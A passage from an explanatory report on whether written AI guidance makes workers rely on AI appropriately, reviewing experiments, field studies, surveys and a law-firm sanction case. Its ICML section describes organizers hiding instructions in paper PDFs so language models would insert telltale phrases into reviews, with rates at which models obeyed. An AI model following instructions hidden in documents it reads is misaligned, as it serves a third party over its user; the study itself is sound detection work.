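The LSE statement also asks students to check whether answers are logically correct "as opposed to just looking good". That advice has aged much better because it doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT fails.

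Some organizations replace their guidance quickly. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) lasted about seven months before the *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) replaced it. The framework's introduction, which Thomas (2024) reproduces in *UK Gov*, calls the framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic", and a newer AI Playbook has since replaced it. But publishing a new document doesn't change what people remember from the old one.

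### When an update moves the errors

An update can also create errors where staff have learned to expect none. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to the hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so her trust in its predictions for them is now misplaced.

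The researchers tested this idea with online workers playing a game. An AI judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Players could accept its verdict, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

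Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so the AI might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players did better than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced errors on new kinds of objects, and they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%.

Before the update, a player who knew exactly where the AI failed would earn $3.20 per 100 objects by accepting its verdicts on the other 80. If she kept the same rule after an update that moved all the errors to objects she used to accept, 65 of the 80 verdicts she accepted would be right and 15 wrong, and she would earn $0.20. If she learned the new pattern, she would earn $3.40.

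Players saw the result of every choice, and their performance eventually settled again. Without such feedback, the clerk could keep following an outdated rule for much longer.

New errors may be common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions were better overall, but they failed on 24% to 60% of the cases that the first versions got right. Most commercial updates probably involve a smaller change.

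Developers can penalize new errors during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) found that tailoring the training to individual users improved this trade-off by around 20% on average, and by far more for some users. An employer that rents a chatbot can't retrain it, but it could keep a few dozen of its own past questions with known answers and rerun them after each update. This would reveal some outdated warnings and some new errors.

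### From one answer to the next

When a guide is out of date or doesn't cover a task, staff have to judge the tool from their own experience. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of test.

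People usually didn't change their estimate when the two questions were unrelated. Wrong answers affected them more than right ones. A model trained on the judgments predicted that, for random pairs of questions, people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some inferences that would be reasonable about a person were wrong about AI. For instance, people who saw a model answer an economics problem correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

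Because people generalize like this, a more capable model can have a higher error rate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and the second all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the first model gets everything right and the second gets a third wrong. The second still solves twice as many problems, so it is the worse choice only if wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the additional correct ones.

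The researchers compared eight models with people's predicted expectations. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale of 0 to 1. Nobody in the study delegated work to a model, and all eight models are now old. The more lasting result is that people's inferences are fairly predictable. A guide could therefore target the likely mistakes, for example by telling the clerk that a chatbot's skill with equations doesn't mean it has read every attachment.

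### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As a tool improves, each check is less likely to find an error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how this can let more errors through. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort, C, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. A person checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C.

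Suppose C is 0.1 and every answer is equally doubtful. She checks all 100 answers and lets no errors through when the AI is right 80% of the time, but checks none and lets five errors through when it is right 95% of the time. Her choice is rational because 95 right answers with no checking are worth more to her than 100 right answers minus 10 for the checking.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. They each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at math to interview. He had built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew the candidates' real math scores. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with an AI read a truthful description of its accuracy, then practiced with it on eight applications and learned after each one whether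 they had been right. These are his estimates for the 32 applications that followed:

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Made the right decision | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate. The table gives little support for this, since a difference of one point in right decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). His conclusion depends on a second score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, and the evidence there is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The evidence that recruiters spent less time with the better AI is much clearer.

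The descriptions seem to have influenced reliance, while Lai and Tan's accuracy figures barely affected it. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions differed in more than the percentage. The 85% AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the numbers had no effect but that the wording might have. The practice round could also explain the difference, since recruiters saw for themselves how often each AI was right.

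Under-reliance was clearest with the perfect AI. Recruiters had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, and the practice round had confirmed this. They still overruled it on about 15% of applications, and all of those decisions were wrong.

Studies of radiologists show that wrong advice can strongly affect people who have come to trust a tool. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported that even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much that early success contributed to their mistakes. Of the 40 later suggestions, 12 were wrong, so the study shows that people can miss even frequent errors, but it doesn't test how they respond to rare ones.

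The radiologists in that experiment always had AI suggestions, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but expertise seems to have protected readers more here than in the mammography study.

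A tool that fails to flag a problem can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Such misses would be rarer in ordinary screening, so readers would have even less reason to expect one.

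### When a human check helps

Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI made the right decision only 74.4% of the time, less often than the AI would have by itself. Collins argues that for simple predictions like these, the firm should remove the recruiters instead of trying to keep them alert.

A much larger body of evidence partly supports him. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

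The result depended heavily on which of the two was better:

| | Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | +0.46 standard deviations |
| AI better than person | −0.54 standard deviations |

In Cabrera's experiment, people working with the AI did better than the AI alone on birds but worse on hotel reviews. On birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI and descriptions of its behavior 90%. On hotel reviews, people alone got 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a checking rule that helped when staff were better than the tool could become harmful once the tool overtakes them, even if staff keep checking the same way.

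*Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues that had a similar result. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Because the cases were written summaries, the trial couldn't test whether GPT-4 would do as well with a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

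People might learn to use AI better if they found out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given participants this feedback. Human–AI teams scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the human or the AI alone in those studies, compared with 0.17 below in the others. The evidence for a difference is tentative, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Many office workers rarely get such feedback either, so the meta-analysis's discouraging average may describe their situation quite well.

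Combining human and AI judgments can also improve accuracy when the two make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because their errors partly canceled out. Human input can therefore still improve results when the AI is better on average.

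Suppose the chatbot gets 95 of 100 questions right, the clerk gets 85 right alone, and their errors are unrelated. Leaving aside the rare questions that both get wrong, they will disagree on about 18, with the chatbot right on about 14 of these and the clerk on about four. If she has no particular reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, her guide should tell her to defer, because always choosing her own answer would lose about 14 right answers to gain about four.

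But those four are most of the chatbot's five errors, and its 95% average doesn't help her identify them. She may know something that does, such as that the legal department keeps recent amendments in a folder the chatbot can't open. Her guide could tell her to accept the chatbot's arithmetic unless she can point to a specific mistake, but always to check that it had every amendment. The second instruction would still apply to a better model if it couldn't open the folder either.

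## Field studies of written rules at work

An instruction to check every contract for missing amendments helps only if clerks follow it in an ordinary week, when they have deadlines and colleagues who may ignore it. Most experiments leave out these conditions, but field studies include them because they observe people doing their real jobs over months or years, with consequences for customers, patients or defendants.

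Field studies also have two weaknesses. Researchers seldom assign workers to rules at random (Almog did with his freelancers), so organizations with a rule may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers also seldom know which AI outputs were wrong, which they need to know to measure calibration. Most studies instead measure compliance, meaning whether people did what the rule asked, or how much people used AI. Neither is a good substitute. For example, staff who halve their use of a chatbot may have given up the half that was helping them.

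### Printed guidance for health workers

Health services and professional bodies have long sent doctors and nurses leaflets, articles and clinical guidelines, hoping to change how they treat patients. *Printed educational materials*, a 2020 review by Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues for the health research organization Cochrane, concludes that such materials "may slightly improve" professional practice and patients' health, compared with doing nothing.

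The review covered 84 studies, and its plain-language summary is worded a little more confidently. It states that the materials "probably improve" practice, as quoted in *Printed educational materials* (2021), a post on an information literacy blog. Cochrane usually uses "may" for low certainty and "probably" for moderate certainty.

The effects are small. *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* cites an earlier Cochrane review in which the share of patients who received recommended care improved by a median of only 2 percentage points. The same article describes a Canadian trial in which family doctors received a one-page summary of a guideline on heart drugs, much like the one-page AI guides that some employers issue. The summary made no difference to how often they prescribed beta-blockers.

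Other reviews differ on whether there is any effect. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, describes one in which Grudniewicz and others concluded that printed materials did not improve primary care physicians' knowledge, their behavior or their patients' health. In another, written materials for self-study improved emergency nurses' knowledge, but many of the studies were small and relied on nurses' self-assessments.

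Giguère and colleagues could not tell which features of printed materials made them more effective, so their review can't help an employer choose between a one-page document and a ten-page one. Half of the randomized trials were at risk of selection bias, meaning the groups may have differed from the start. The evidence also doesn't show how printed materials compare with other ways of changing practice, such as training.

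These studies measured compliance with medical advice that was not about AI, and its effects on patients. An AI guide could easily be less effective, because the contracts clerk has to recognize a risky kind of answer before she can use her guide. A doctor usually knows when a clinical guideline applies, since it typically recommends a treatment for a condition she has already diagnosed. On the other hand, an employer can require staff to read its guide, while a doctor can throw a leaflet away without reading it.

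### Journal policies on AI writing

Academic journals have written rules about AI, and researchers can look for the effects of those rules across a very large number of published papers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use in writing, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no policy that the researchers could identify.

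He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Language models use some adjectives much more often than human authors do, so the researchers treated each group of abstracts as a mixture:

Observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the share of AI content. If an adjective has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 in human writing, 11 in 10,000 in AI writing and 3 in 10,000 in a group of abstracts, α is 0.2. The actual method finds the value of α that best fits all the adjectives together. It estimates α for a group of papers and can't show whether a particular author used AI. Three other detection methods found similar trends.

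From 2023, the estimated share of AI content rose at about the same pace in journals with and without policies, with no significant difference in monthly growth rates. This result concerns the amount of AI use, and the paper's title overstates the policies' failure. Almost all the policies allowed AI help with writing as long as authors disclosed it, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce it. Only the 27 bans were clearly meant to reduce AI use, and they were too few to analyze separately.

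The comparison would also have trouble detecting a real effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so the papers they counted as coming from journals with policies include many published before the policy. Even with millions of papers, their test compared only a few dozen monthly growth figures for each group. The method also can't distinguish sentences polished by AI from sentences generated by it, which matters for rules like the 2026 policy on position papers at NeurIPS, an AI conference. That policy allows authors to use AI for copy-editing but requires people to have written most of the paper.

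Disclosure is a better test of compliance, because most of the policies required it. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of that period to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Even then, they estimate, only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

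About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from those journals. If journals with and without policies contributed similar numbers of papers to the search, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use when a rule required it.

Some of the missing disclosures may be in cover letters or submission forms, where a few journals ask for them but readers never see them. Authors who used AI only to correct their grammar may not have had to disclose it. These exceptions seem unlikely to explain most of the 40-to-one gap. He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the rules or are unsure what counts as use, and that others fear editors and reviewers will think less of their work.

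### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

Unlike journal authors, who may never have read the AI policy that applies to them, reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), who assess other researchers' papers, had explicitly agreed to one of two policies. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing, except for incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish a finished review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

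*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers then tried to detect reviews written with a language model. In the PDF of every submitted paper, they hid an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person would not see it. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person checked every review that the software flagged.

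The organizers found and deleted 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 reviewers. They also rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. They estimated the chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001.

The study measures compliance, and it gives only a minimum for the number of violations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden instruction mainly catches reviewers who give the model the PDF and paste its answer straight into the review. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the text, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In tests before the deadline, most models obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so even with those models, up to a fifth of the pasted answers could have gone undetected.

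The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under Policy B, which allowed some AI use. The violation rate under Policy A must therefore have been higher. If half of all reviews had been under Policy A, for example, the detected rate would have been about 2%.

Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had flagged text in more than half of their reviews. The others may have broken the rule occasionally, perhaps when a deadline was close, though some probably had other reviews that weren't detected. Most of these reviewers must have known about the rule. The failure is more likely at the last step between a guide and a decision, where a person knows what to do but does something easier.

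A ban is also the simplest kind of rule to test. Policy B is more like a typical staff guide, because it permits AI for some parts of a task and forbids it for others. It lets a reviewer ask a model to explain a concept in the paper but not to summarize the paper. The hidden phrases can't show whether she followed this rule, because a model could also insert them while polishing a review she wrote herself.

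Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, so the case provides no evidence about calibration. Some reviewers may have read the paper carefully and corrected what the model wrote. ICML's policy allowed the organizers to assign some reviewers to A or B at random and compare the results. That comparison could show whether the rules change papers' scores, but it would still need an independent standard for which scores were right.

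### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A Kentucky law set rules for how judges acted on a prediction tool's results. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied more than 130,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge with details of the case and the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which came from a points checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

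In June 2011, a new state law recommended requiring no money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright estimated the law's effect by comparing changes in decisions about low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with changes in decisions about high-risk defendants:

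| | Judges required no money before the law | Change due to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk cases | 31% | +15 points |
| Minor offenses with no risk factors | 66% | +14 to 15 points |
| White defendants | 31% | +17.5 points |
| Black defendants | 30% | +9.4 points |

She also looked at cases close to the cutoff between moderate and high risk, where defendants had similar scores but only some had a recommendation in their favor. Before the law, judges already treated moderate-risk defendants more leniently, by 6.1 points at the cutoff. The gap grew to 13.7 points after the law, which puts the estimated effect of the recommendation at 7.6 points. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably ignored before. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to 6.2 points.

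These effects are large compared with those of printed materials in medicine. But judges received the recommendation with each case and had to give a reason to depart from it, so it worked more like an on-screen prompt than a handbook. Judges also kept a lot of discretion, and still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

The recommendation gave most judges no new information about the defendant, because they already heard the risk level. It changed decisions even for people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors at all, whom judges would have recognized as low-risk without a checklist. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In her model, a judge requires money when:

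P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if the judge doesn't require money bail, and P(detention) is the chance that he will stay in jail if she does. The costs are harms to the judge herself, mainly to her reputation. Suppose misconduct would do her 10 units of harm and detention 1, and half of the defendants who have to post bail stay in jail. She then requires bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If she can point to the legislature's recommendation when something goes wrong, misconduct might do her only 5 units of harm, which would raise her threshold to 10%.

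The results fit this model, but the judges may simply have thought they should respect a new law. If the model also applies to workplaces, written guidance could have a side effect. A guide that lists contract summaries among a chatbot's strengths could make the clerk more willing to accept a summary, even if her opinion of the chatbot stays the same, because she can cite the guide if the summary turns out to be wrong.

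Before the law, white and Black defendants with the same risk scores had similar chances of lenient bail, but the recommendation helped white defendants nearly twice as much. Most of this difference arose because some judges responded to the recommendation more than others. Individual judges seldom treated their own white and Black defendants very differently. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for every 10-point increase in the share of the judge's defendants who were Black. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient. A single written rule can therefore widen a gap if some offices follow it more than others.

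Albright's study measures compliance with the recommendation. It can't show whether judges' reliance on the checklist became better calibrated, partly because a defendant who stays in jail can't miss court, so nobody finds out whether he would have. Her main estimates are also averages over about two years, which would hide any gradual return to old habits.

### When the risk score was wrong

The closest thing to a field test of calibration happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from public records for most cases. Written guidelines strongly encouraged them to have the highest-scoring cases investigated. If the model's score for the risk of a child's removal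 from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some records, often as zero, and had shown workers some wrong scores as a result. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared workers' decisions when the score was right and when it was wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

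No guide could have warned the workers about a fault that nobody had noticed, but they had heard the caller describe the situation and could read the family's records. If the software had counted a parent's criminal record as zero, a worker could still see the record and investigate despite a low score.

The result doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors, though. A worker who never looks at the score might investigate 80% of the cases that deserve a high score and 40% of those that don't. She would appear to follow 80% of correct high scores but only 40% of mistaken ones, without having detected any errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so workers as a group were not ignoring it. Still, some of their apparent skill at rejecting wrong scores may be independent judgment. That may be nearly as useful to the county as detecting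 the errors, since it protects children from errors that nobody knows about.

The study also provides less evidence about large errors, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A "wrong" score here means one that would have been different with correct inputs, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction. Workers may have good reasons to reject a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

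In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that state guidelines recommended, and Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes to study how much the recommendations mattered. Albright reports that both mistakenly high and mistakenly low recommendations affected the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offenses, and tended to discount those that were too harsh. Judges therefore corrected some errors but were influenced by others, even though they knew the facts of each case.

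### Questioning answers in everyday conversations

Most of these studies concern rules or tools with a narrow purpose. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how people respond to general-purpose chatbots. They used 489,283 real exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from two collections, one of conversations people had shared publicly and one of conversations people had agreed to let researchers use. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

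Users visibly questioned the answer in 28.7% of those cases, either by asking for support, such as a source, or by disputing the answer. In the remaining cases, they carried on without comment.

Conversations varied widely around that average. Biswas and Lin looked separately at those with at least five relevant exchanges. In the most skeptical tenth of these, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% fell into this group, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One possible reason is that users soon notice when code fails but may not notice when a paragraph is misleading.

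The wording of the answer was less strongly linked to how users responded. When a chatbot expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher, after adjustment for factors such as topic and length. When it suggested checking the information, the ratio was 23% higher. These figures don't show that the wording caused people to check, because either cue may be more common in answers that deserve questioning. They suggest at most a modest effect, which is consistent with the mixed results of experiments on warnings.

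Users often had little evidence to inspect. Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that found these appeals was wrong about a third of the time, and some of the original links may be missing from the collections. Even so, answers that appealed to an authority were far more common than answers with a source a user could open.

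Biswas and Lin measured visible questioning, not compliance or calibration. They did not know whether users had written guidance or whether the answers were right, so a user who challenged a correct answer counted the same as one who caught an error. A language model sorted the messages into categories. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "questioning" labels, but nobody estimated how many cases of questioning the model missed.

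The measure also leaves out the kind of checking that most guides recommend. A user who asks the chatbot "Are you sure?" is counted as questioning the answer. But if the clerk opens clause 14, finds the amendment and then asks the chatbot about something else, she is counted as accepting "sixty days".

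## Worker surveys and reports of failures

In surveys, workers can report checks that don't appear in a chat log. But their responses depend on what they remember and are willing to admit, and a worker who accepted a wrong answer from an AI tool often doesn't know it was wrong. Surveys are therefore better evidence of whether workers know their employer's rules than of whether their reliance is calibrated.

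### Knowing the rules and breaking them

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 32,352 of whom were working. It ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. The samples came from online panels and broadly matched each country's adults by age, gender and region. The University of Melbourne paid for the study together with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, but the university's researchers ran it independently.

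One survey question was whether the employee's organization had "put in place a policy or provided guidance" on using generative AI at work. About two in five employees said that it had, and almost one in five did not know. A "yes" could refer to a ban or a rule about customer data, so the share with written capability guidance was probably smaller. People who said yes had heard of a policy but may not have read it. If the employers of those who did not know had issued any guidance, these workers were unaware of it and so could not use it to decide when to rely on AI.

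Asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 34% of employees who used AI answered never, 24% rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. The two-thirds who had done this therefore include people who may have done it only once or twice. Desmarais (2025) made a much stronger claim in a Euronews article, writing that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work. Asked about habits such as verifying AI output and considering a tool's limitations, about half of employees on average said they did these things most of the time or always.

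Using output without evaluating it isn't necessarily overreliance, because the output may have been right. A more relevant finding is that 56% of respondents said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. But that figure leaves out any mistakes they didn't discover and any right answers they rejected.

Workers with an AI policy reported breaking rules more often than workers without one:

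| What employees said their organization had | Reported behavior such as uploading company information to public AI tools |
|---|---|
| A ban on generative AI | 67% |
| A policy guiding its use | 56% |
| No policy | 33% |
| Didn't know | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The comparison is only weak evidence of this, because workers can hardly break a policy that doesn't exist, and some organizations may have introduced a ban after discovering misuse. The true rates may also be higher, because people tend to underreport bad behavior even in anonymous surveys, and ICML's organizers had to hide instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke a rule they had agreed to follow.

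Employees with AI training were also more likely than those without it to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. More of them said they regularly evaluated its output (53% compared with 40%). Perhaps training teaches people what counts as misuse, so they recognize more of it in their own work.

There is less good evidence on whether staff understand their employer's AI policy. Korn Ferry's *Are You Violating AI Policy?* (2025) reports that nearly 60% of US workers surveyed had used AI in unapproved ways and that half called their company's policies unclear. The consulting firm doesn't identify the survey or describe its sample, so these figures deserve little weight.

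### Confidence and checking

In the Melbourne study, employees who trusted AI more at work tended to report engaging with it less critically, once the researchers accounted for factors such as AI literacy. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers through Prolific, an online research platform, and found a similar pattern for individual tasks. Most of its authors worked at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for office work.

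Participants described 936 tasks for which they had used generative AI, about three each, and said whether they had thought critically while doing them. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

Both patterns could reflect good judgment. People who know the AI is reliable at a task have less reason to check its work, and people with expertise are better able to find errors. But the researchers didn't test whether the AI's output was correct, so they couldn't distinguish justified confidence from overreliance.

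The survey also relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done. To explain the questions, Lee and colleagues first showed them examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. These examples may have prompted participants to recall more of their own.

Participants said they didn't think critically because they weren't aware that they needed to, were short of time, didn't see it as part of their job, or didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer. A guide can make the contracts clerk aware of the risk and tell her that checking is part of her job, but it can't give her an extra 15 minutes or teach her contract law.

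### A clear plan and happier workers

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a CESifo working paper, examines whether AI use goes better for workers whose employers have a clear plan for it. The data come from a panel run by the polling company Gallup, where Makridis works, and cover 33,743 US workers between 2023 and early 2026. Most of them took part more than once.

Survey respondents reported whether their organization had "communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating artificial intelligence" into its business practices. This is a poor measure of written capability guidance, since a firm could have a clear plan to use AI on every invoice without telling anyone where the AI makes mistakes. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say yes. Makridis thinks people may infer a strategy from how their managers communicate, whatever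 the formal policy.

Workers who reported a clear plan were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week. Frequent use also went along with better feelings about work when people reported a plan. The table shows how the link between frequent AI use and each outcome differed for workers with a clear plan, in standard deviations:

| | Comparing different workers | Following the same workers over time | Following workers who changed employers |
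|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.15, but imprecise |
| Burnout | −0.07 | No clear difference | −0.23 |
| Job satisfaction | +0.14 | No clear difference | +0.22 |

The second column removes lasting differences between people, such as ambition. Most of the difference in engagement disappears, and the other two become too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the pattern in the first column therefore probably comes from the kinds of people who report a clear plan.

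The results for job changers are more striking but come from fewer than 4,000 survey responses. Gallup's data doesn't identify employers, so Makridis assumed that a worker had changed jobs if her reported time with her employer fell by more than a year. Among these workers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more burnout, and a clear plan offset most of this. But a worker who moves to a better firm may get a kinder boss and higher pay along with the plan. Makridis doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

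When Makridis compares different workers, frequent AI use is associated with 0.115 standard deviations more burnout without a clear plan and about 0.04 more with one. The link is weaker with a plan but still positive, although the paper's summary says a clear plan tends to reverse it.

He also found that frequent users reported larger productivity gains from AI when they had more trust in their organization's leaders. These gains were the workers' own estimates, and the paper does not measure whether their reliance was calibrated. A clerk who stopped checking the chatbot's answers would finish sooner, and might feel more productive and less burned out until a wrong answer caused her firm to miss a notice period.

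### Law firms that already had a rule

Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist or invent quotations from real ones. This output is plainly wrong, and courts have punished lawyers for filing it.

Gordon Rees, a US law firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, adopted an AI policy in June 2023 and sent it to all its lawyers. The policy barred them from releasing AI-prepared material "absent the prior verification of the accuracy of the same by the user", the firm later told a court (Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, 2025). In July 2025, one of its lawyers still filed a motion containing invented quotations and citations in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy case.

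The US Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) describes several warnings to Preston. The judge had already questioned her at two hearings about sources that didn't support her arguments. In August, opposing lawyers listed the false citations in her motion. Less than 90 minutes before the next hearing, she filed another brief with more errors, including one of the same invented quotations.

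At that hearing she denied that anyone had used generative AI. She said she had finished a younger lawyer's draft without checking the citations as well as she should have. According to the court's account, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025), she later admitted knowing that someone else had used AI to prepare the motion. She also admitted that she had taken the case to help a friend, had little experience with such cases and lacked the time to make up for it.

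The firm argued that the problem would not have arisen if she had followed its policy. That is probably true, but the policy made "the user" responsible for verification, and she said the user was someone else. Ignorance of the risk also can't fully explain what happened, because before she filed the second brief she had received warnings about her own citations that were far more specific than anything in a staff guide.

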